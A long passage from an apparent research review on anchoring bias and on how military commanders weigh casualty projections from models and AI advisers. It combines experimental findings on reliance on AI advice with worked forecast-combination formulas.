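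The meta-analysis found weak or null effects for random numbers and for incidental ones, which people come across without comparing them with the quantity they are estimating. Some earlier results fit this. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) showed that a number could influence estimates without any comparison, but only if people paid enough attention to it. According to Chapman and Johnson, five pages of arithmetic with large numbers raised people's later estimates of cancer cases, while one page did not. *Replicating anchoring effects*, by Collins, cites an attempt by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis to repeat a well-known experiment in which random numbers changed what people would pay for ordinary goods. The attempt found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries.

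The wheel of fortune, with its index of 0.36, is therefore a memorable demonstration but a poor guide to how random numbers usually affect estimates. A good part of ordinary anchoring also seems likely to come from people treating the number as a hint. This can't explain all anchoring, since Chapman and Johnson found a significant effect even among participants who said the anchor was uninformative.

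### What strengthens or weakens the pull

A meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once, so it is weak evidence about causes. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested more directly what changes the size of the anchoring effect, in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. More extreme anchors produced larger effects, and so did cognitive load (a second mental task that competes for attention). Less diagnostic anchors, which carry less information about the quantity, produced smaller effects. Debiasing instructions and greater subjective knowledge also went with smaller effects. It made little or no difference whether the anchor was precise or round, whether people learned which direction to adjust in, whether they had an incentive to be accurate, or whether a page break separated the anchor from the estimate.

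A more extreme anchor can shift estimates by a larger amount even when people move a smaller share of the way toward it. With an index of 0.35, projections 3,000 apart would separate two groups' estimates by 1,050. With an index of only 0.2, projections 20,000 apart would separate them by 4,000. Chapman and Johnson found a similar pattern with lotteries, where anchors as high as 28 times a lottery's expected value still influenced the prices people set, but by a smaller proportion at the far extremes.

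The two large projects disagree about whether incentives for accuracy reduce anchoring. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects in studies that offered incentives, but the experiment found little or no difference. The experiment is the better guide, because studies that pay for accuracy may also differ from the rest in other ways. The older evidence collected by Chapman and Johnson also mostly showed no reduction. Researchers used to take this as a sign that people do not adjust from anchors that others give them. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) disputed that inference in *The effect of accuracy motivation on anchoring and adjustment*. Someone who can't tell whether an anchor of 6,000 is too high or too low could try very hard and still get no closer to the truth.

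The finding on cognitive load is less secure than its sample size suggests. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated experiments by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich and found no effect of load. The two results may not conflict, because Epley and Gilovich's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* dealt with anchors that people come up with themselves, while the 2024 experiment gave people the anchors, as a briefing slide does.

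*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* concludes that its results fit adjustment and noise best and selective recall less well. The support for adjustment is hard to reconcile with the failed time predictions. Both could be true if a busy person's own estimate becomes vaguer, which would let the anchor influence it more without cutting any stepwise adjustment short. Nobody has shown that this happens, and several mechanisms may well operate together.

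### What this implies for a machine's projection

Commanders pay attention to a casualty projection in a briefing. It estimates the quantity they must judge, and it comes from software that the staff presumably trusts. The quantity is also uncertain, and commanders in wartime are busy. Most of these conditions are associated with stronger anchoring in the civilian experiments, so the weak results for random numbers offer little reassurance. A projection from a model that people believe to be informative probably pulls estimates much more than a random number would, although some of that pull would be a reasonable response to evidence.

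The precision of a projection probably matters little, so 6,137 should pull a commander's estimate about as strongly as 6,000. High stakes may not protect a commander from this pull, though laboratory experiments create stakes with bonuses, which are a poor substitute for responsibility for soldiers' lives. If a typing error turned 6,000 into 60,000, a commander who noticed the error would treat the number as much less informative, but one who only thought it pessimistic might shift their estimate further than the correct figure would have shifted it.

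Which explanation is right matters most when a staff withdraws a number. Suppose an officer discovers an hour after the briefing that someone ran the casualty model with the wrong enemy strength, and tells the commander to disregard the 6,000. If the commander had moved only because the figure seemed informative, the estimate should fall back toward 2,000. If the figure had made the commander think of minefields and street fighting, those thoughts would remain and keep the estimate somewhat higher. The weak effects of random numbers favour the first outcome, but they come from people who knew the number was worthless when they first saw it, whereas the commander had an hour to think about a battle that might cause 6,000 casualties.

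## When following the machine's number is an error

Any pull toward an uninformative anchor is an error, whether the anchor is a number from a wheel spin or a casualty projection that turns out to be worthless because someone entered the wrong enemy strength. Such a number may improve somebody's estimate, but only if it is close to the truth by luck.

A sound model's projection is evidence, so a commander shouldn't ignore it. Adopting it outright is also an error when the commander knows something relevant that the model leaves out. The final estimate alone doesn't show whether the commander gave the projection too much weight, too little or about the right amount.

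The outcome also doesn't show whether a commander was wrong to follow the machine's number. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because rain was forecast, though the day stays dry. They argue that researchers should judge the choice by the information the person had. By that standard, a commander who relied on a good model may have made the best possible estimate even if it proved badly wrong.

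### The best weight on a machine's number

Suppose a commander privately expects *x* casualties in a campaign and a model projects *A*. Assume that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many campaigns, and independent, meaning that the error in one gives no clue to the error in the other. The commander's errors have a standard deviation of *σ*ₕ and the machine's have a standard deviation of *σ*ₘ. If the commander gives the machine a weight of *w*, the final estimate is (1 − *w*)*x* + *wA*, and its average squared error is

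(1 − *w*)²*σ*ₕ² + *w*²*σ*ₘ²

A higher *w* shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−2(1 − *w*)*σ*ₕ² + 2*wσ*ₘ² = 0

*w* = *σ*ₕ² / (*σ*ₕ² + *σ*ₘ²)

So the best weight on the machine's number is the human error variance divided by the sum of the human and machine error variances. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on merging forecasts, traces this method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. As *σ*ₘ grows, the weight falls toward zero, which is the right weight for a random number such as the result of a wheel spin.

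If the standard deviations are 3,000 for the commander and 1,500 for the machine, the best weight on the machine is

9,000,000 / (9,000,000 + 2,250,000) = 0.80

A commander who expected 12,000 casualties and saw a projection of 20,000 should settle on 18,400. One who moved 35 percent of the way to the projection, like the commander in the opening case, would say 14,800. Over many campaigns, the second commander would do worse than the machine alone, though the smaller adjustment might look like healthy independence.

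Now suppose the machine overstates casualties by 4,000 on average and nobody has noticed. This bias, *b*, adds its square to the machine's average squared error, and the best weight falls:

*w* = *σ*ₕ² / (*σ*ₕ² + *σ*ₘ² + *b*²) = 9,000,000 / 27,250,000 = 0.33

The table gives the typical error of the final estimate (the square root of the average squared error) at several weights.

| Weight on the machine | Typical error, unbiased machine | Typical error, machine with a bias of 4,000 |
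|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.35 | 2,019 | 2,457 |
| 0.80 | 1,342 | 3,470 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 4,272 |

A weight of 0.35 is far too low for the unbiased machine and almost ideal for the biased one. The usual weights assume unbiased forecasts, as *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes. If the staff knew about the bias, they could subtract 4,000 from every projection and go back to a weight of 0.80. An unnoticed bias might come from outdated loss rates or deliberate tampering.

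The weight doesn't have to be exact. With the unbiased machine, a weight of 0.70 or 0.90 would raise the typical error only from 1,342 to 1,383. A commander mainly needs to know roughly how accurate the model is and whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low.

These formulas also treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, which is often wrong for casualties. A shortage of hospital beds can lead to deaths, while a surplus wastes money. *Forecast combinations* reports that the best weights depend strongly on this kind of asymmetry. A commander who stays close to a high projection when planning hospitals may be prudent, though the same figure could be a poor basis for deciding whether the attack is worth making.

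### Evidence counted twice

The best weight changes if the commander and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, it becomes

*w* = (*σ*ₕ² − *ρσ*ₕ*σ*ₘ) / (*σ*ₕ² + *σ*ₘ² − 2*ρσ*ₕ*σ*ₘ)

For the unbiased machine above, a correlation of 0.5 raises the weight from 0.80 to 1. The commander's estimate is still informative on its own, but it no longer helps correct the machine's errors, so the commander should adopt the machine's number unchanged.

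The machine's number can also deserve zero weight when the commander already has the information behind it. Suppose a commander's knowledge of the troops and the plan suggests 6,000 casualties, and an intelligence report on the enemy suggests 12,000. Both estimates are unbiased and independent, with error standard deviations of 3,000, so the commander averages them and expects 9,000. The staff then presents a projection of 12,000 from a model that used only the intelligence report. The commander's estimate already includes that report, so it should stay at 9,000.

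The formula for correlated errors gives this answer, but a commander who treats the projection as independent will use the simpler formula. The average of the two sources has an error variance of 4,500,000 and the projection has one of 9,000,000, so the commander gives the projection a weight of one third and moves to 10,000. This gives the intelligence report two-thirds of the total weight instead of half. The typical error rises from 2,121 to 2,236, while the commander believes it has fallen to 1,732.

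In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse what economists call correlation neglect, which here means ignoring the overlap between what a person knows and what an AI system knows. In their model, the benefit of the system's advice is the new information it adds, minus the loss from combining it badly with what the person already knows. When the overlap is small, people benefit from the advice even if they neglect the overlap. When it is moderate, advice from a strong system can improve their decisions, but advice from a weak one makes them worse. When it is high, either the person or the system should decide alone.

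This result is theoretical, but there is evidence that experts make the mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found experimentally that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists treated the predictions as independent of their own information and also gave the predictions too little weight. A commander could likewise count an intelligence report twice and still underuse the new information in a projection. The overlap in information is probably large in a headquarters, where the same reports often reach both the commander and the people who run the model.

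### The dispute over the pass-or-fail experiments

Researchers disagree about when reliance on a machine counts as a bias. One dispute concerns two experiments in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The task was civilian and involved no numerical estimates. Online workers used ten facts about a student, such as absences and past failures, to predict whether the student would pass or fail a class.

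Participants first practised on 15 student cases. The researchers told them that an AI model was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases on which it was that accurate. Its accuracy on the pool of test cases was only 66.5 percent. In the first experiment, which had 47 participants, the researchers also reversed 8 correct predictions among the 36 test cases, so the predictions shown were only 58.3 percent accurate. They wrote that they gave the 85 percent figure to induce anchoring bias.

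Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67 percent of the time when they had 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time reduces anchoring, but the trend was barely statistically significant, and Röseler and colleagues detected no effect of time on anchoring in their four studies.

The second experiment had 479 participants. The AI model used only seven of the ten facts and was right about 60 percent of the time, though participants again heard that it was 85 percent accurate. One group worked alone and four groups saw the model's predictions. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, people working alone were right 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 to 43.8 percent for the groups that saw its predictions. Rastogi and colleagues attributed the drop to anchoring bias.

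Jason Collins (2025) replies in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that the participants were using the information they had. The researchers had told them the model was 85 percent accurate, and the practice cases had confirmed it. Collins adds that the same reliance helped when the model was right. Overall accuracy was 61.9 percent for people working alone and between 61.0 and 61.9 percent for the groups with AI predictions, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

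A short calculation supports Collins. Suppose a participant is 70 percent sure that a student will fail and the model predicts a pass. If the model is 85 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the participant's, the probability of a pass is

(0.85 × 0.30) / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) = 0.71

The participant should follow the model if it is accurate enough. If it is only 58.3 percent accurate, however, the probability of a pass is 0.37 and the participant should overrule it. The researchers had given participants a false figure for the model's accuracy.

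Other studies have the same problem. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI. Only 10 of them gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best response. Even then, the information was sometimes wrong, most often because researchers stated one accuracy for the model and then showed cases on which its accuracy was different.

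Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring bias as giving the AI prediction more weight than Bayes' rule would. They measured how often people agreed with the model, but did not work out how often people should have agreed with a model they believed to be 85 percent accurate. Their second experiment shows that a wrong prediction can lead people away from answers they would otherwise have got right. This effect is worrying, but it does not show that anyone reasoned badly.

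Collins doesn't show that the participants reasoned well, either. They may have given the predictions too much or too little weight for a model with 85 percent accuracy. Collins also argues that people give AI advice too little weight more often than too much. The radiology experiment fits that view, as does *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), where participants still gave some weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

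Commanders could easily be given a false accuracy figure too. Rastogi and colleagues point out that a model's real accuracy can realistically differ from its stated accuracy when it is used on cases unlike those it was trained on. For example, a casualty model that did well on desert battles might do badly in a city. If the vendor still quotes the desert results, a commander who relies on them will make poor estimates without having reasoned badly. The remedy is to correct the accuracy figure. Training commanders to resist machine numbers in general would make them worse at using the good ones.

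### Limited adjustment as an economy of effort

Thinking takes time, so a commander may have good reason to stop short of the best possible estimate. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested the theory that people choose the number of adjustments away from an anchor that best balances time against error. Under this theory, some pull toward the anchor remains because removing it would take more time than the added accuracy is worth.

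In experiments on anchoring, participants saw ten past departure times for a bus and predicted when it would leave on a day it was running late. Different groups lost points for each unit of error, for each second they took, for both or for neither. In one experiment, participants first said whether the bus would leave before or after a particular time, which served as the anchor. They adjusted 44.4 percent of the way from the anchor to the correct answer when they lost points only for errors, and 24.5 percent when they lost points only for time. In another experiment, where participants supplied their own starting points, the figures were 57.8 and 19.6 percent.

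People adjusted more when accuracy was rewarded, as the theory predicts. The experiments are weaker evidence that they adjusted by the ideal amount, because Lieder and colleagues tested only two levels of each cost. The percentages also exaggerate how far people fell short, because nobody could know exactly when a given bus would leave. Even the best possible forecaster would not have adjusted all the way to the actual time.

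The theory also has to explain why incentives for accuracy made little or no difference in the large experiment on moderators, and why Röseler and colleagues did not find steady adjustment over time. The results may differ partly because Lieder and colleagues let participants decide how long to think and taught them what they needed to know about the buses.

If the theory is right, an officer with two minutes to judge a strike has a better excuse for stopping early than a commander with two weeks to plan a campaign. An extra hour of thought is worthwhile when thousands of casualties are at stake. Even when stopping early is a sensible use of a busy commander's time, the estimate is less accurate than it could be, and a staff could improve it by giving the job to someone with time to do it properly.

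### A test for a command

A command could find out in an exercise whether its officers follow a model too closely. The staff would give a large group of officers the same plan and randomly vary the model's projection within its uncertainty. If the model projects 20,000 casualties with an error standard deviation of 1,500, half of the officers would see 18,500 and the other half 21,500. The anchoring index (here the difference between the two groups' median estimates divided by the 3,000 difference between the projections) is the weight that the officers gave the projection.

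The staff would then compare that weight with the best one. To avoid the flaw in the pass-or-fail experiments, the staff should tell officers how accurate the numbers they see are. Shifting the projection by 1,500 in a random direction doubles its error variance, from 2,250,000 to 4,500,000. For officers whose own errors have a standard deviation of 3,000, the best weight therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and the medians should differ by about 2,000. If the medians differed by 2,700, the officers would have given the model too much weight, and if they differed by 1,050, too little.

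This comparison requires a record of how far officers' and the model's past estimates were from the actual results. If Garlasco is right that nobody compares expected civilian deaths with actual ones, no such record exists for collateral damage estimates. A command without a record could still do a simpler test by running a simulation a thousand times, showing every officer the full distribution of results, and then giving each officer a headline figure from one run, with an explanation that a computer picked that run at random. The headline figure adds no information to the distribution, so the best weight on it is zero and any shift toward it is an error. The test would show whether a prominent number sways officers, but not whether they trust the model too much.

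Officers can also give a model the right weight on average but the wrong weight in particular cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between two losses, one from following an AI system too often or too rarely overall and the other from failing to tell situations apart. Officers who give a casualty model a weight of 0.67 in every scenario might be following it too closely in cities and not closely enough in open desert. A command would have to repeat the test for each kind of operation to detect this.

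## How far people adjust numbers supplied by algorithms

Civilian experiments give a rough idea of the weight of advice that a command might find in its own tests. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the description of its source suggested low quality, 37 percent when the description was neutral, and 48 percent when it suggested high quality.

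Suppose a commander estimates 2,000 casualties and then sees a model's projection of 6,000. Those three weights would produce final estimates of 3,280, 3,480 and 3,920. If commanders behave like the participants, a staff could raise the final estimate by 640 just by describing the model as good instead of poor.

That is a small difference, considering how much advisers can differ in accuracy. Half is the right weight for an independent adviser who is as accurate as the person being advised. A third may be far too much for a bad model, and half is too little for a model that is much better than the commander. The description of the source was the only characteristic that independently predicted how far people moved; age, gender and the individualism of a participant's culture did not.

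These averages cover advice from people as well as from algorithms. All participants also answered before they saw the advice, unlike a commander who sees the slide first.

### The same number from a person or a machine

In most of their experiments with members of the public, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Many researchers at the time expected people to distrust algorithms. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then saw the figure of 163 pounds. Some read that an algorithm had calculated it, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one.

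The figure was in fact the average of 415 people's guesses, and the true weight was 164 pounds. An estimate this accurate should get a weighting close to 1, so both groups relied on it too little. The preference for the algorithm also appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs and guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise, including security professionals.

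The belief that people distrust algorithms owed much to experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, participants became less willing to choose it over a worse human forecaster. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the mistakes chose the algorithm's forecasts more often than their own. A commander's reaction to a casualty model may therefore depend heavily on whether its last projection was visibly wrong.

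### Letting people alter the forecast

Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could alter its forecasts. People who could do so were also more accurate, mostly because more of them used the model.

Collins reanalyzed the data to see how the alterations affected accuracy. Among people who chose the model, those who could change each forecast by up to 10 points were about as accurate as the unaltered model. Those who could change ten of the forecasts by any amount made them less accurate. So being allowed to alter the forecasts made people more willing to use the model, but their changes did not improve its accuracy.

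The participants had little information that the model lacked, so this result may not justify restricting commanders to small adjustments of a good model's projection. A commander who knows that the attack will come as a surprise may have good reason to make a much larger adjustment.

In a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Collins, people with AI help usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The analysis covered 370 effect sizes from 106 studies.

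### Overrating one's own evidence

In a more recent experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied why people give machines too little weight (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025; latest version August 2026). Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, and OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. The probabilities were calibrated, so anyone who followed the machine on statements it rated 95 percent likely to be true would have been right about 95 percent of the time. When the machine was confident, participants were right significantly less often than they would have been by following it.

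Participants trusted the machine about as much as they should have, but they put too much faith in their own reading of the statement. Suppose the machine gives a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour, and a participant's own knowledge, independent of the machine's, justifies odds of 2 to 1 against. If true and false statements are equally common, the combined odds are 9 to 2 in favour, a probability of 82 percent. If the participant treats the same knowledge as justifying odds of 12 to 1 against, the combined odds become 9 to 12 and the probability falls to 43 percent, so the participant answers "false" even though they gave the machine's estimate its proper weight.

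At least 7.7 percent of the participants' wrong answers came from combining the evidence badly. Participants also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, but this did little to reduce the quality of their own information.

The radiologists in the earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues instead underrated the machine itself. The difference matters to a command that wants its officers to make better use of a good model. Publishing the model's track record should help officers who doubt the model, but it may do nothing for those who accept the record and still overrate their own judgment. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* cites related work by Caplin and colleagues, in which how much people of a given ability benefited from AI depended on whether they knew their own ability.

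In the fact-checking task, the best arrangement was to use the machine's answer when its confidence was high and leave the other statements to people. Showing people the machine's probabilities for those other statements barely improved the results. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, full automation would do nearly as well as the best collaboration. That conclusion depends on calibrating the machine against thousands of statements with known answers, and nobody has a similar set of data for military campaigns.

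### When the machine's number is far from one's own

People treat advice close to their own estimate differently from advice far from it, and a single average weight doesn't show this. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, ran six three-session studies in which people rated companies' credit with help from an AI system more accurate than they were. When the system's advice was further from a participant's first estimate, the participant was more likely to revise but relied relatively less on the advice. The effect varied with people's experience of making such decisions.

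As with extreme anchors, an estimate far from the commander's own can still shift the commander's judgment more than a closer one, even if it gets less weight. Giving it less weight can be sensible, because a very different estimate is more likely to contain a mistake. But an estimate close to what the commander already thinks adds little, so commanders who discount distant estimates are discounting the ones they could learn most from.

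The participants' first estimates also came to resemble the system's advice over time. Lee, Woo and colleagues report in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, an earlier paper from the same research, that participants recruited from South Korean universities rated ten companies per session and saw the advice only after making a first estimate. Any resemblance therefore came from what they had learned in earlier rounds.

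The weight of advice can understate a model's influence on someone whose first estimates the model has already shaped. Suppose a commander would once have expected 2,000 casualties from a plan for which the model projects 6,000. After months of working with the model, the commander's first estimate for the same plan is 4,000, and a weight of 0.35 raises it to 4,700. The measured weight is only 0.35, but the model has moved the commander 2,700 of the original 4,000, or 68 percent of the way. If the model is good, the commander has learned from it, but if it has a steady bias, the commander has learned the bias too, and writing down a first estimate will no longer reveal it.

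Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of having another source of information. It kept people's first estimates from becoming so similar to the system's advice, but when it happened to be close to that advice, people were more willing to adjust toward the system. In a headquarters, a casualty figure from the last campaign could likewise make a commander more willing to adjust toward a model's projection, even if the model's loss rates came from that same campaign.

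### Starting from a wrong number

In other experiments people see the machine's number first and have to correct it, which is closer to a commander's position when looking at a slide. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise already graded 5 out of 10, with each of its five answers marked right or wrong. The fair grade was 8 in some versions, where four answers were right, and 2 in others, where only one was. Each teacher saw one version and read that either a colleague or an algorithm had chosen the 5.

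The supplied grade was always three points off. When it was too harsh, teachers' own grades still differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.39 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.59 if it came from an algorithm. When it was too generous, the average errors were 1.93 points with a colleague's grade and 1.81 with an algorithm's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Teachers' grades therefore retained about half of the error when the supplied grade was too harsh and somewhat more when it was too generous, although the checklist made the right grade easy to work out.

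Goulas and colleagues report that the algorithm label made the remaining error 22 percent larger in the harsh case. That estimate adjusts for teachers' age, education, subject and county, and its confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points. The raw averages differ by only 14 percent. The label effect seems to be real, but its size is uncertain.

Their explanation, that a harsh grade makes an algorithm look competent and so leads teachers to defer to it, is less convincing. When asked after grading, teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the human colleague in both cases. No teacher graded the exercise without seeing the 5, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring and how much from teachers' ordinary leniency or severity. It would also be a stretch to treat a pessimistic casualty projection as equivalent to a harsh grade.

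The effort needed to correct a number also affects whether people accept it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, while participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

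Scepticism helps when people can look up the answer, as they could here, but it would help less with a good forecast that nobody can check. The finding about effort probably generalizes better. If planning software lets users accept a projection with one click but requires a written justification for changing it, they will accept more wrong projections.

### Forecasting with language-model assistants

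People can ask a language model where a number came from, dispute it or request another. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affected people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 participants forecast six quantities for the end of that year, including the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea and the exchange rate of the rouble. One group had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to follow the practices of the best human forecasters. Another had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

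When asked directly, the flawed assistant overestimated the migrant arrivals by 471 percent and the rouble rate by 70 percent. The good assistant was closer on all six questions. Yet the people who used the flawed assistant made errors 28 percent smaller than the control group's, compared with 24 percent smaller for those who used the good one.

Much of this odd result came from one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, where many people were wrong by several orders of magnitude and the flawed assistant's high forecasts happened to help. Without that question, the reductions were 41 percent for the good assistant and 29 percent for the flawed one. Schoenegger and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data. They had no group without an assistant, and they did not collect first estimates, so weight of advice cannot be calculated.

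The flawed assistant looks much worse when the forecasts are pooled. Excluding the Bitcoin question, the average error of the group's median forecast, scaled to make the questions comparable, was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the flawed one. An assistant can therefore make most individuals' forecasts more accurate while making the group's median forecast less accurate.

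Suppose the true figure is 2,000 casualties and three officers working alone estimate 200, 2,100 and 9,000. Their average error is 2,967, but their median is off by only 100. A flawed assistant then suggests 4,000, and the officers change their estimates to 3,200, 3,500 and 4,500. Their average error falls to 1,733 because the extreme estimates have moved closer to the true figure, but their median is now off by 1,500 because all three are too high.

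Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to one another became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. A single share price is weak evidence about accuracy, since the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if Nvidia had risen enough. But the shift toward optimism and overconfidence does not depend on what the price did next.

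The assistants have improved greatly since 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI models had matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) questions what the scores measure. On questions that had a prediction market, the benchmark gave forecasters the market price, and by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters it had tested had demonstrably beaten that price. Even so, an ordinary forecaster should now give a leading model much more weight than when Schoenegger and colleagues ran their experiment.

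People may also consult more than one machine. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play a forecasting game about running a city. When they saw recommendations labelled as coming from both an organisation's AI system and a personal AI assistant, they gave their own first forecast roughly a third of the weight. The two recommendations together got about two-thirds, well above the share that a single adviser usually gets. With the same weights, a commander who first estimated 2,000 and then saw two models both project 6,000 would arrive at about 4,670.

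The extra movement makes sense only if the second model adds information. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Averaging three equally accurate models whose errors correlate this strongly cuts the typical error by about 8 percent, compared with 42 percent if their errors were independent. Some of the correlation doesn't reflect flaws in the models, because they all err when an event happens that they had reasonably given a low probability. But it still limits how much their agreement can reassure a commander.

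Spiro also looked for signs that language models had influenced Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The forecasts moved toward the models' later answers, but no more than their movement toward the truth could explain. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually good.

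### Too little weight on average, too much on a wrong number

People can give an algorithm's numbers too little weight in general and still make worse judgments by following particular wrong ones. Both happen when people give accurate and inaccurate numbers about the same weight.

Suppose a commander's own casualty estimates have a typical error of 3,000, and a model's projections have a typical error of 1,000 in 95 percent of campaigns. In the other 5 percent, a fault such as an outdated figure for enemy strength raises the model's typical error to 8,000. If the model's errors are unbiased and independent of the commander's, the best weight on the model is 0.90 when it is sound and 0.12 when it is faulty. For a commander who cannot tell the two cases apart, the best single weight is 0.68.

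| Weight on the model | Typical error, sound projection | Typical error, faulty projection | Typical error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.40 | 1,844 | 3,672 | 1,976 |
| 0.68 | 1,176 | 5,524 | 1,685 |
| 0.90 if sound, 0.12 if faulty | 949 | 2,809 | 1,118 |

A commander who always gives the model's estimates a weight of 0.40, roughly what people give advice in the experiments, is underusing the model. But on the faulty projections, the commander does worse than with no model. A researcher who studied only the faulty projections would therefore conclude that the commander relies on machines too much, rather than too little, as the full set of cases would suggest.

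Persuading this commander to trust the model more would reduce the overall error from 1,976 to 1,685, but would raise the error on faulty projections from 3,672 to 5,524. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the worst errors do. Teaching the commander to spot faulty projections would help with both sound and faulty ones, and could reduce the overall error to 1,118 if the commander recognized every fault and corrected it properly. But the Greek teachers had a checklist showing that the grade they were shown was wrong, and on average they still left about half or more of the error uncorrected.

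## Experiments with intelligence analysts, officers and security officials

Most of the evidence so far comes from students, online workers and civilian professionals, but some experiments used people who do military or intelligence work or are training for it. A test like the one described above for a command, in which officers see the same plan with different casualty projections, would best match a commander's situation. None of the experiments described here did that, though a defence ministry may have run such a test without publishing it. The closest gave security professionals an algorithm's numbers about civilian matters and political events. Others gave officers a colleague's threat assessment, or gave military personnel a machine's advice about a target and asked them for a decision instead of an estimate.

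### Security professionals and an algorithm's numbers

For the last experiment in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, and 301 online workers for comparison. Everyone guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. They then saw a number that the researchers attributed either to an algorithm or to other people, and answered again.

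The professionals adjusted their estimates toward the advice much less than the online workers did (Cohen's *d* = 0.60), and gave it less than the 30 percent weight that is usual in such experiments. The online workers relied more on the algorithm than on other people. The same was not true of the professionals, who heavily discounted both and so seem to have been resisting advice in general rather than algorithms in particular.

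Logg and colleagues conclude that this resistance made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. When the advice came from an algorithm, the online workers' final forecasts were better than the professionals'. But the evidence covers only three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12 percent chance of the cyber sanctions, which were imposed on 29 December 2016.

The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which here runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on the sanctions, an average of 0.68. Someone who answered "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.50. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these professionals took little advice, but it does little to show that they should have taken more.

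It is also unclear how much of the difference came from professional experience. The professionals were seven years older on average, and only 3 of the 70 were women. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups probably differed in many ways besides expertise.

### Officers who start from the last threat assessment

Military intelligence analysts normally begin a threat assessment by reading the previous one. In *Influences on threat assessment in a military context*, Bang and Liwång (2016) tested how this practice affects the new assessment and found that officers were averse to lowering a threat level someone had already set.

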